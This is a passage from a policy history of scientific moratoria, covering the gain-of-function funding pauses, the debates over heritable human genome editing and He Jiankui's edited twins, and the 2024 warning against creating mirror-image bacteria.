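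### The rival statements of 2014

In 2014 US government laboratories shipped live anthrax bacteria that should have been killed, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild bird flu sample with H5N1. None of these incidents involved an enhanced pathogen, but they made it harder to argue that the best laboratories could be trusted to avoid mistakes.

On 14 July the Cambridge Working Group (2014), led by the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, responded with a statement that accidents with regulated pathogens were happening more than twice a week in American laboratories. It wanted researchers to curtail the creation of new potential pandemic pathogens until someone had made a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of the risks and benefits and compared the work with safer approaches. The group had 18 founding members. Most were laboratory scientists and epidemiologists,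 according to CIDRAP's *Experts call for risk-benefit talks on lab-modified pathogens*.

A second group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, soon answered that research on dangerous pathogens "can be performed safely and is essential". CIDRAP's *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens* quotes the group's objection to the kind of assessment Lipsitch wanted: the results of research "are often unanticipated and accrue over time", so nobody can calculate the benefits accurately in advance. This is a reasonable point about basic science, but it supports caution as much as it supports continuing, because no one can show that benefits they can't estimate outweigh a small chance of a pandemic.

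Vincent Racaniello, a Columbia University virologist, seems to have first suggested the second group on his podcast. According to a listener's notes on virology.ws' *Scientists for Science*, Racaniello thought the "twice a week" figure was misleading and feared that the Cambridge group would dominate any conference on the subject.

Hundreds of scientists signed one statement or the other. *Disparate foundations of scientists' policy positions on contentious biomedical research* (Edelmann et al., 2017) used 19,257 of their papers to identify their specialities and collaborators. Specialists in virology and immunology tended to support the research. Working in a field concerned with the risks, such as public health, predicted opposition less strongly. The supporters formed a close-knit community, while the opponents came from a looser mix of disciplines.

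Virologists know the most about how safe their laboratories are, and they also have the most to lose from a ban. Either fact could explain this finding, and the study can't separate the two explanations. Edelmann and colleagues treat both sides' positions as legitimate.

In 2012 the leaders of the disputed work voluntarily agreed to stop, but in 2014 they refused. The Cambridge group could ask them to hold back, but most of its own members did not do these experiments and so had nothing to stop. That left the decision to the funders.

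### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

On 17 October 2014 the White House announced its funding pause on such work with influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It then did much of what Lipsitch's group had asked for, paying a contractor, Gryphon Scientific, for a risk-benefit analysis and arranging two international symposia. But Epstein describes the pause as a response to the laboratory accidents, which had also prompted the Cambridge statement, so the statement's influence is hard to isolate.

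Francis Collins, then director of NIH, later said that the pause had halted 21 projects. Over the next three years, before the new policy was ready, NIH made exceptions that let ten of them restart, five on flu and five on MERS.

Officials also had to decide which projects the pause covered. NIH was funding work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, where researchers combined parts of different bat coronaviruses and tested the hybrids in mice with a human receptor. NIH judged that the pause did not apply, but it required the researchers to stop and report back if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original strain. After COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan, that decision became notorious. NIH has said that the viruses in this project were too different from the COVID-19 virus to have given rise to it, and there is no conclusive evidence about whether the pandemic began in a laboratory.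 At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul and Fauci shouted at each other over whether NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan. Epstein points out that by the term Paul meant any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci meant work that required special review.

The pause ended for NIH in December 2017, when its parent department adopted a new review framework. This one covered experiments on any pathogen if they were likely to create one that was highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. In seven years the department reviewed only four proposals under it. It approved two that the pause had frozen, after changes to reduce the risk. It funded only the less risky parts of the third and rejected the fourth.

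That number surprised people who had helped to write the policy. In a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did work that might create such pathogens. Some may have misunderstood the definition, and several may have worked at the same place, but the gap is large enough to suggest that risky projects were escaping review. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, notes that critics had long argued that these policies failed to restrict the most dangerous experiments.

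### From review to prohibition

In May 2024 the Biden administration announced broader rules, partly in response to the Wuhan controversy. According to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), the rules required special review for more studies but were narrower than an earlier proposal. Epstein's main complaint is that they dropped the No Blue Sky principle, which would have allowed researchers to build a pandemic pathogen that nature was unlikely to produce.

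The rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Donald Trump signed an executive order to replace them and suspend federally funded research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function". That July NIH suspended more than 40 awards. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 related to tuberculosis, and reported that an NIH official had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is an odd focus for a policy meant to prevent pandemics. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy that followed, says officials also halted some antibody research with no direct connection to pathogens.

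That policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research on any biological agent if the work has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making an agent more harmful, helping it to spread and changing which species it infects. An independent board will examine borderline projects to check that they fall outside the ban. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose up to five years of federal life science funding.

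The ferret studies would almost certainly fall within this definition. Under the 2013 and 2017 frameworks, officials could approve such work if they thought it justified. The new policy appears to rule that out, yet a footnote says that potential benefits for developing medical products "should be weighed" against the harm. Researchers can't easily tell from this which experiments the government will refuse to fund.

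Even Lipsitch, who had campaigned for tighter controls for more than a decade, was uneasy about the policy. He says in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that officials could implement it in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to deter all kinds of infectious disease research. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) warned that shutting down such broad categories of work would weaken the country's response to outbreaks.

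Much depends on guidance that each funding agency must write. One passage of the policy gives the agencies 120 days, until 17 November 2026, and another gives them 180, until mid-January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirmed that suspended projects would stay suspended until NIH's own requirements were in place. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes with entries as late as 16 November, still told researchers to watch for those requirements.

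### How far each pause reached

| | Voluntary moratorium, 2012–13 | Funding pause, 2014–17 | Suspension under the 2025 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogens covered | H5N1 flu | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Any |
| Work halted | Number of projects unknown; 39 researchers signed | 21 projects, 10 of them later exempted | More than 40 NIH awards |
| Duration | 12 months | 38 months | Since 2025; still in force in mid-November 2026 |
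| Work without US funding | Covered if the researcher had signed | Not covered | Not covered |

The government's pauses lasted longer, probably stopped more work, and depended much less on the researchers' consent. Fouchier and his colleagues could end their own moratorium when they thought its aims had been met, but researchers on NIH grants could not end the government's 2014 pause.

The voluntary moratorium had a wider geographic reach than the American funding ban. Its signatories worked in several countries, and those who signed the letter ending it included Wendy Barclay in Britain, Ilaria Capua in Italy and Hualan Chen in China. An American funding rule can apply to American-funded work abroad, as it did at Fouchier's laboratory in the Netherlands, but it cannot stop a foreign government or a company from paying for the same experiment.

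The 2026 policy acknowledges this gap and now requires institutions that take federal life science money to report risky work they fund in other ways. Extending the ban to everyone in the United States would need a new law, and officials have so far promised only to explore the options. Laboratories with no federal funding are "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, and failing to do so may count against them if they later apply for federal money.

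## Heritable genome editing: calls for a moratorium and the scientist who ignored them

The US government could pause flu experiments because it was paying for them. It has much less control over the editing of human embryos. For three decades, Congress has barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys embryos, with a few narrow exceptions, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*. NIH therefore has almost no such grants to withdraw. From 2015, scientists tried to hold back the birth of gene-edited children mainly by publishing statements, and they argued for years about whether to call for a moratorium. In November 2018 a Chinese biophysicist, He Jiankui, announced that two such children had been born.

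### Editing a patient and editing an embryo

CRISPR-Cas9, a gene-editing tool introduced in 2012, uses a strand of RNA to find a chosen stretch of DNA and an enzyme to cut it. The cell then repairs the cut, and scientists try to steer the repair so that it changes the gene.

Doctors already use CRISPR on somatic cells, the cells of the body that do not produce eggs or sperm. In 2023 American regulators approved Casgevy, which edits the blood-forming cells of people with sickle cell disease. A mistake in such a treatment can harm the patient, but the patient's children are very unlikely to inherit it. Injecting CRISPR into an egg at fertilisation could change every cell of the resulting child, including those that later make eggs or sperm, so the child could pass the change on. Biologists call this heritable, or germline, editing.

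Embryo editing could also be cheap. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) quotes an estimate of a few thousand dollars per embryo, while somatic treatments routinely cost millions per patient. But CRISPR often edits some of an embryo's cells and misses others, or edits them differently, which is called mosaicism. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so a good result from those cells doesn't show that the rest are sound.

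Scientists can also edit an embryo in a dish, study it for a few days and never start a pregnancy. Much of the disagreement in 2015 was about whether to allow even this kind of research.

### Two texts in March 2015

By early 2015 researchers had heard rumours that someone had edited human embryos. On 12 March Edward Lanphier and four colleagues published a comment in *Nature*. A week later *Science* published a letter from David Baltimore and 17 others, including Paul Berg and the CRISPR pioneer Jennifer Doudna. Doudna had gathered a group in Napa, California, that January to discuss the problem. The group's model was Asilomar, which Baltimore and Berg had helped to organise.

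| | Lanphier and colleagues | Baltimore and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Editing embryos in the laboratory | Stop | Continue, openly |
| Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Stop | "Strongly discourage" |
| Editing patients' somatic cells | Continue | Continue |
| Main concern | A public outcry that would set back somatic treatments | Clinical use before anyone had properly discussed its safety and ethics |

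Lanphier ran Sangamo BioSciences, a company developing somatic treatments, and chaired the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry group. He had a commercial reason to keep embryo editing away from his field, and he and his co-authors were open about it. Scientific American's *DNA Editing of Human Embryos Alarms Scientists* quotes their fear that an outcry "could hinder a promising area of therapeutic development". The philosophers Gyngell, Douglas and Savulescu, in *Germ-line editing*, called the reasoning "seriously flawed", pointing out that IVF also had unpredictable effects on future generations when doctors introduced it. That is a fair answer to the argument from unpredictability, but it doesn't address the worry about a backlash.

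Lanphier's request failed almost at once. In April a Chinese team published the first experiment using CRISPR on human embryos. The embryos they used could not have developed into babies. Baltimore later defended the team's right to publish.

### From "irresponsible" to conditionally acceptable

In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese scientific academies held an international summit in Washington. Baltimore chaired its twelve-member organising committee. In the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), the committee wrote that it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with any clinical use of germline editing until researchers had resolved the safety and efficacy issues and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. The committee found that no proposed use met these conditions, but it supported laboratory research on embryos.

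Xconomy's *Gene Edit Summit Leaders Stop Shy Of Call To Ban Germline Changes* reports that the committee deliberately avoided the words "ban" and "moratorium". The practical effect was the same for scientists who accepted the statement, since they were not to start a pregnancy. But the committee set no date and gave nobody the job of deciding when society had reached a consensus. The scientists also faced pressure to go ahead. A parent whose newborn had died of a genetic disease after six days of seizures told them to "just frickin' do it".

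In February 2017 a committee of the US National Academies published a report on human genome editing. The committee still opposed clinical use for the time being, but listed ten conditions under which trials might become acceptable. For example, the trial had to aim at preventing a serious disease, there had to be no reasonable alternative, and researchers needed credible data on the risks.

Many readers took this as a loosening. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* (Brokowski, 2018) cites the German Ethics Council's view that opinion had shifted from ruling out heritable editing while its risks were unknown to allowing it once researchers had measured those risks accurately. Brokowski's own comparison of 61 ethics statements supports that reading, since it lists a call for societal consensus for the 2015 summit but not for the 2017 report. Under the 2015 statement, a safe technique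 could still be unacceptable because the public did not want it. The 2017 report made it easier for a scientist to believe that meeting a list of mostly technical and medical requirements was enough.

Only nine of the 61 statements expressly called for a moratorium, and three expressly rejected one. Nearly two-thirds said heritable editing was impermissible for now, so most of the field's official bodies discouraged it without calling for a moratorium.

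### What He Jiankui did

He Jiankui, who worked at a university in Shenzhen and had trained at Rice and Stanford, recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. His team injected CRISPR into the women's eggs at fertilisation to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. Some people inherit two broken copies of this gene and resist infection. Twin girls were born in 2018. The news broke just before the second international summit, in Hong Kong, where he defended the experiment in front of many of the people who had written the guidance.

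The twins had little to gain from being edited. Fertility clinics could already wash HIV out of sperm, so the embryos did not need editing to avoid their father's infection. According to He Jiankui's own data, neither girl had the natural protective variant, and one still had a working copy of the gene.

Several American scientists knew at least part of He Jiankui's plan. Michael Deem, his former doctoral adviser at Rice, co-authored the unpublished paper. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of a pregnancy by email in April 2018 and replied that the experiment risked the child's health and that he would rather not be kept informed. Stanford reviewed the conduct of three of its researchers who had been in contact with He Jiankui and concluded that they had raised serious concerns and taken no part. Nobody who knew about the plan went public. The norm against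 creating edited babies depended on scientists being willing to report one another, and it was unclear whom a scientist in California should have told about a trial in Shenzhen.

He Jiankui also claimed to be working within the guidance. He cited the 2017 report in defence of the trial, and published his own ethical principles in a journal the same week the story broke. The journal later retracted them. The report supported the trial much less than he claimed, because washing sperm was a reasonable alternative and he ran the trial in secret. But he could present the experiment as meeting a set of conditions, which would have been harder if the leading scientists had simply told everyone to stop.

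In December 2019 a Chinese court convicted He Jiankui of illegal medical practice, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, then about $430,000. The court found that his team had forged ethical approval documents and revealed that a third gene-edited baby had been born. His university had already dismissed him. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) reports that by May 2025 he was out of prison and continuing gene-editing research without government support.

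### The call for a fixed term

In March 2019 Eric Lander, head of the Broad Institute, a genetics research centre in Massachusetts, and 17 others called in *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable editing. Berg signed, as did Charpentier, who had developed CRISPR with Doudna. Countries would agree to allow no clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years according to Science News' *A Nobel Prize winner argues banning CRISPR babies won't work*. Each country could then decide for itself, provided it first announced its intentions, took part in international discussion and established broad agreement at home. Laboratory research could continue. The group expected countries to comply voluntarily, the Los Angeles Times (2019) reports.

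Four of the old summit committee's twelve members signed the proposal: Berg, Lander, the philosopher Françoise Baylis and the biochemist Ernst-Ludwig Winnacker. Baltimore, Doudna and George Daley, the dean of Harvard Medical School, were among those who did not.

Baltimore thought a moratorium "draconian" (Cohen, 2019, *New call to ban gene-edited babies divides biologists*). Daley asked who would decide when to lift it, and worried that it would encourage legislators to pass more restrictive laws (WHYY, *Call for global moratorium on creating gene-edited babies*). The scientists at Asilomar had the same fear, but it gave them a reason to agree on restraint. Doudna thought a moratorium might drive researchers into hiding. She also told Scientific American that the time for one had passed and that scientists needed enforceable rules, with penalties such as losing funding, laboratories or the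 right to publish (*Scientists Call for a Moratorium on Editing Inherited Genes*). The Harvard geneticist George Church, who wanted stronger "carrots and sticks", noted that laws in the United States and China were already stricter than the voluntary scheme.

Lander's group had partly answered Daley, since their proposed moratorium had a fixed term and left later decisions to national governments. They had no good answer on how to enforce it. But the penalties Doudna proposed were compatible with a moratorium, and penalties are easier to justify when everyone knows exactly what the rule is.

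An explicit moratorium in 2015 would probably have lowered the chance of He Jiankui's experiment somewhat, particularly if it had specified where to report a breach. The Stanford law professor Henry Greely (2019) observes that He Jiankui "expected to be hailed as a hero". Someone who wants his colleagues' admiration should care about what they condemn, and their wording in 2015 was fairly mild. However, a comment in BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans* argues that a moratorium wouldn't have stopped him, because he acted secretly and against a clear consensus. The forged documents support that view.

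Governments did not adopt the 2019 proposal. The heads of the US academies and the Royal Society instead set up an international commission, which in 2020 described the conditions a first clinical use should meet. The World Health Organization's advisers proposed a registry of research.

### What has held clinical use back

No further birth from an edited embryo has come to public notice since He Jiankui's third. The statements are only one possible reason.

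The law is a stronger restraint, at least in the largest countries. In the United States, Congress has attached a rider to its spending bills every year for roughly a decade that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering proposals for clinical trials involving edited embryos. Since such trials can't lawfully proceed without the agency, the rider, named after Representative Robert Aderholt, effectively bans them, whoever funds them. But it lapses if Congress fails to renew it. The arguments of 2015 may have helped it pass, though opponents of abortion had their own reasons to support limits on embryo research.

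China had rules against implanting edited embryos before 2018, but they had little force. Tetsuya Ishii, a bioethicist at Hokkaido University, had warned in March 2015 that China did not strictly enforce similar rules. In 2021 China made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases. That law and He Jiankui's sentence have changed the consequences a Chinese scientist can expect after an announcement like his.

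Professional norms have worked best where someone could enforce them. The Broad Institute's written licences for its CRISPR patents forbid germline use, which constrains any company that needs those patents. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov openly discussed implanting edited embryos, first to prevent HIV and then inherited deafness. Scientists around the world condemned his plans, but he also needed a regulator's permission, and Russia's health ministry called clinical use premature. Rebrikov has not announced a pregnancy.

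Technical failures have also given cautious clinics a good reason to wait. Besides causing mosaicism, CRISPR can cut DNA in the wrong place, and embryos sometimes lose a whole chromosome after a cut.

Medical demand is tiny, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can use IVF and choose an unaffected embryo. Editing would help the few whose embryos would all inherit the disease, such as two parents who both have sickle cell disease. A 2019 analysis of 19 disorders, cited by Undark, found that such couples account for fewer than a dozen American births a year. The 2020 commission estimated that India might have up to 200 such couples with beta thalassaemia, another blood disorder, and that sub-Saharan Africa might have thousands with sickle cell disease.

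Low demand explains why hospitals have not pressed for permission, but it gives less protection against companies that want to offer something other than disease prevention. At a conference in Berkeley in June 2025, Max Berry, co-founder of Nucleostream, claimed on a slide that germline modification "is Only for Enhancement". Berry said nearly everyone in the room wanted a smarter baby or something similar. Intelligence depends on many genes as well as upbringing, so editing might do little to raise it, but parents may pay for treatments that don't work.

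### The ten-year call and the companies

In May 2025 three organisations called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable editing: the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT), the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy, and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which Lanphier had chaired in 2015. They cited the lack of evidence that it is safe, the small number of people who would benefit while other therapies are improving, and the absence of a global ethical consensus (ISCT, 2025). BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes that the statement has no legal force and is meant to guide legislatures.

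These organisations represent people who develop somatic treatments, so they still have the interest Lanphier had. That doesn't make their safety argument wrong, but it means that most of their members, like the Göttingen physicists in 1957, are promising not to do something they weren't planning to do.

Start-ups went ahead with plans for heritable editing. That summer Cathy Tie, a biotech entrepreneur, announced a company called Manhattan Project, later Manhattan Genomics. NPR (2025) described it as the first to say publicly that it would try to create gene-edited babies. Two other start-ups had similar ambitions. Preventive says it wants to find out whether editing can safely correct severe genetic conditions, and Bootstrap Bio advertises genes for height and intelligence. In November the three organisations that had called for a moratorium repeated the call in ISCT's *Global Scientific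 Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), citing news reports of commercial efforts to make heritable editing seem normal.

Estimates of how long the science will take vary widely. Berry said that with enough money "you could probably get this done" abroad in 12 to 24 months. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who later became an adviser to Preventive, thought in June 2025 that the technology would be ready in three to five years. The three organisations expected the necessary safety research to take "much more than a decade".

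The locations these companies have considered suggest that national laws restrain them. Preventive has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Bootstrap Bio's co-founder has talked about testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated economic zone in Honduras. A company that cared only about scientific opinion would have no reason to move, since scientists could learn of its work and criticize it wherever it took place.

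Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after what Tie called "co-founder conflict", and she launched Origin Genomics, which says it will operate only in the United States and follow the applicable rules. But the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing, reports in *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* that she hopes to use state "Right to Try" laws, which give patients access to unapproved treatments, to get around the federal prohibition. Stein (2026) reports in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that the company was testing its technology on cells in New York by September 2026.

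### Better tools and a weaker consensus in 2026

In June 2026 Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University released a study of base editing in human embryos. Base editing changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. The researchers edited a cholesterol gene and two blood genes. *Base Editing Rewrites Embryo Genomes Precisely* (Palmgren, 2026) reports that they detected no large deletions or chromosomal abnormalities at the target sites. Most of the embryos were mosaics, however, and embryos stopped developing when the team delivered the editor as RNA instead of as a protein. *Nature* published the study in September. The first author, Štěpán Jeřábek, said in IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026) that many safety questions remained before anyone could consider clinical use.

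Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher at the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that Egli's team may have broken a "gentleman's agreement" limiting embryo editing in American university laboratories. If there was such an agreement, it was never strict. An Oregon group had published embryo-editing work in 2017, and the summit committee had approved of such research in 2015. Egli's experiment would have broken only the wider halt Lanphier had wanted. The bar on federal money did not prevent private funding, and one of the experiment's funders was Genomic Prediction, a company that sells genetic tests for IVF embryos and so had an interest in the results.

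The study did weaken one practical reason for waiting. Later that month the biologist Knoepfler called for a temporary moratorium on heritable editing because the science was moving so quickly (*New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, 2026). In August Smith and Hunt repeated the case for waiting at least ten years (*Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, 2026).

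Some scientists privately disagree. In an article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, a journalist described hearing from researchers who "secretly think" it is time to relax about editing embryos, but who were mostly too timid to say so in public. Nobody knows how many of them there are, but if there are many, the published statements make the field look more united than it is. Stanley Cohen suspected the same of the show of hands at Asilomar.

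## Mirror life: a warning before the technology exists

He Jiankui could ignore the statements on genome editing because he already had the tools. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against making a bacterium built entirely from mirror-image molecules. Nobody yet knows how to make one, but two of the 38 estimate in Think Global Health that scientists could build one within 10 to 30 years.

### Why a mirror bacterium might be dangerous

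Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, a property called chirality. All known life builds DNA and RNA from right-handed units and proteins from left-handed ones. Chemists can also make the reversed versions. Drug developers like these because the body's enzymes mostly can't break them down, so a mirror drug might last longer and provoke less of an immune reaction.

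The same durability would be alarming in something that reproduces. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, their warning in *Science*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argue that a mirror bacterium would function like an ordinary one but that other organisms would struggle to fight it. Immune systems detect bacteria largely through receptors that fit molecules of the usual handedness. To make antibodies, the body also relies on enzymes that cut up a microbe's proteins, and in experiments, mirror proteins resist this. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect a mirror one, and many microbes that eat bacteria might not eat it.

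The scientists acknowledged that their analysis was uncertain, but they could not rule out that mirror bacteria would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They also rejected Asilomar's solution of using weakened bacteria that should die outside the laboratory, because the safeguards might fail or someone could deliberately remove them.

### How the group formed, and who paid

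Chemists at Purdue University had raised the danger briefly in 1992, after another team made the first mirror-image protein. Few people took it seriously, because a whole mirror organism seemed remote. In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists, but no immunologists, met in Virginia to suggest adventurous projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute told Ornes (2026), in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. That year the foundation awarded two grants for work towards mirror cells, totalling nearly $4 million, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

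People outside the field raised the alarm. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, had been studying catastrophic biological risks since about 2016. In 2019 it began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to research biosecurity questions, including mirror life. According to Ornes, Esvelt took his worries to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman in February 2022, hoping Relman would find a mistake in them. Relman didn't, and neither did the immunologists and ecologists he consulted.

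Relman and the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak then worked with a group of researchers who tried to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. The group included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had received part of the 2019 grant. In early 2024 Relman and James Wagstaff, of Open Philanthropy, visited Glass, who had spent much of the previous 20 years developing synthetic cells. "The more this went on, the more I started feeling ill," Glass recalled. Adamala and Glass signed the article, as did Michael Kay, a biochemist who, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, had also once hoped to help create mirror life.

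The J. Craig Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria* states that the institute and its staff received no funding for this research. But Open Philanthropy had paid for some of the early inquiry, and one of its employees helped persuade Glass. Now renamed, it also helps fund the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that members of the group set up to continue the discussion. *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), from GESDA, a Geneva foundation that studies emerging science, notes that mainstream public agencies funded the early science, while philanthropies concerned with existential risk have been associated with the campaign against it.

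Several of the people the funder helped to convince had wanted to build mirror cells themselves, which is the best reply to the concern that a funder looking for catastrophic risks may be too ready to find one. They gave up that ambition, whereas the somatic gene-therapy groups that called for a moratorium on embryo editing mostly gave up nothing. The sacrifice was still fairly small, since Adamala carried on making synthetic cells of the ordinary handedness. Frueh (2026), in *The Risks and Benefits of Synthetic Cells*, reports that Adamala's laboratory has now made one that grows, copies its DNA and divides.

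### What the article asked for

A 299-page technical report accompanied the article. Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody be allowed to do research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to support it. They also wanted to prevent the earlier steps of making a complete mirror genome and a full set of mirror proteins. They sought no new restrictions on mirror molecules for medicine or on synthetic cell research that does not directly help anyone build a mirror bacterium.

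The restriction would end if "compelling evidence" emerged that mirror life was not extraordinarily dangerous. Adamala and colleagues set no end date, so by Kaan and colleagues' definition they were asking for a ban rather than a moratorium. That was reasonable given that they saw little benefit in ever making a mirror bacterium, whereas Berg's group expected to resume valuable experiments once they had suitable precautions.

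### Who has made a commitment

Several meetings followed in 2025. The British government's science office held a roundtable in January, and the Institut Pasteur in Paris and the University of Manchester hosted conferences later in the year. The US National Academies held a two-day workshop in September at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. The organisers planned another meeting in Singapore for autumn 2026.

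The responses range from refusals to fund research to nonbinding statements. Ireland (*Danger in the mirror*, 2026) and Ornes describe most of them.

| Who | Position | Force |
|---|---|---|
| The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and several other US funders | Will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror organisms | Binds their grantees |
| UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder | Added mirror biology to its guidance on research with "potential misuse risk" | Guidance; no announced refusal to fund |
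| Participants at the 2025 Asilomar anniversary meeting | Mirror life should not be created unless research convincingly shows that the risks are not severe | None |
| UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee | Recommended a precautionary global moratorium | None |
| The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board | Warned in March 2026 that the ability to make mirror life was growing | None |

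A committee of advisers to UNESCO proposed the moratorium, though news reports sometimes attribute the proposal to UNESCO itself. Alta Charo, a law professor who co-chaired the 2017 report on human genome editing, pointed out at the Washington workshop that nobody could enforce the moratorium.

Major scientific bodies have been more cautious. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the record of that workshop, lists participants' views without endorsing any. One participant thought it premature to identify measures for reducing the risk. The Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) used a mirror microbe as a hypothetical case and found that it raised questions existing oversight was not designed to handle. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific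 bodies had not at least declared a moratorium on direct attempts to create mirror life. He called the moratorium "a simple ask".

No country appears to have passed a law against making a mirror organism. In July 2026, the RAND report *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) was still urging the United States to commit clearly to not developing a mirror organism, even if it suspected others of doing so, and to work with China on shared restraint.

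It is hard to be sure that everyone has stopped, because outsiders know only what laboratories choose to tell them. That same month Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reported that no research group was known to be trying to create a mirror organism. Kalra and colleagues write that "some laboratories have articulated the goal" of building a mirror cell. Both can be true, since a laboratory can announce a goal years before it starts work, or abandon it later.

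### Where to draw the line

Few scientists defend building a whole mirror bacterium, and few want to stop research on mirror molecules. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says the molecules "are not a focus of concern". Scientists mainly disagree about an intermediate step, the mirror ribosome.

A ribosome is the part of a cell that assembles proteins from genetic instructions. Chemists now have to synthesize mirror proteins chemically, and a mirror ribosome might make the proteins much more efficiently. That would be useful for producing drugs, but a self-replicating mirror cell would also need mirror ribosomes. By the summer of 2025, one laboratory had made parts of a mirror ribosome, according to Evans (2025).

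Adamala wants researchers to stop before anyone completes a mirror ribosome, because she thinks the remaining steps to a mirror cell would be fairly straightforward. Her limit is stricter than the 2024 article's, which did not mention ribosomes. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, thinks the medical uses justify the work. In Ornes's paraphrase, Zhu sees a "foundational gap" between a ribosome and a living organism. Fady would rather nobody made mirror ribosomes, but could accept their use outside cells if researchers never put one into a living organism or synthetic cell.

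Participants at the Washington workshop did not agree on how much work would remain once someone built a mirror ribosome. Andrew Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas, suggested that the ribosome might be a red line. Joel Schneider, a member of the planning committee, thought significant technical hurdles might still lie between a ribosome and a self-replicating organism. A ban on mirror ribosomes would prevent useful research and add little safety if Schneider is right, but if Adamala is right, waiting until someone starts to assemble a cell could leave too little time to intervene. A ban would also affect chemists like Zhu much more than the biologists who build synthetic cells of ordinary handedness.

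Charo warned that poor definitions can stop research that nobody meant to stop. In the 1990s, she said, legislators who wanted to prevent the birth of cloned people sometimes wrote bans that also covered pure laboratory work.

### Scientists who doubt the danger

Zhu told Ornes that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science". That is a good reason not to panic, but it doesn't tell us whether a mirror bacterium would be harmful if someone made one. Ellington doubts it would be, ranking the threat at "about position 382" on his list of possible harms to humanity, though he wants more study because so much is unknown. In *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026), Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, points out that nobody knows whether such organisms would be viable or competitive outside tightly controlled conditions.

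A more specific objection is that immune systems might detect mirror bacteria more easily than the warning implies. Natural glycans, the sugar chains that coat cells, contain both left- and right-handed sugars, including on some pathogens, and immune systems can recognise both. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was also sceptical at first, because the body can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind and signed the article after considering the earlier stages of an immune response. Antibodies may not help much if the cells that should trigger the response never detect the bacterium.

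Researchers can test parts of this disagreement without making an organism, for example by exposing immune cells to individual mirror molecules. Fady's centre has listed such experiments, and its computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against a mirror bacterium. Experiments on molecules could make the warning considerably more or less convincing, but the only direct way to find out how a complete mirror bacterium would fare in soil or in a human body would be to make one.

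### Why restraint is cheap and success hard to prove

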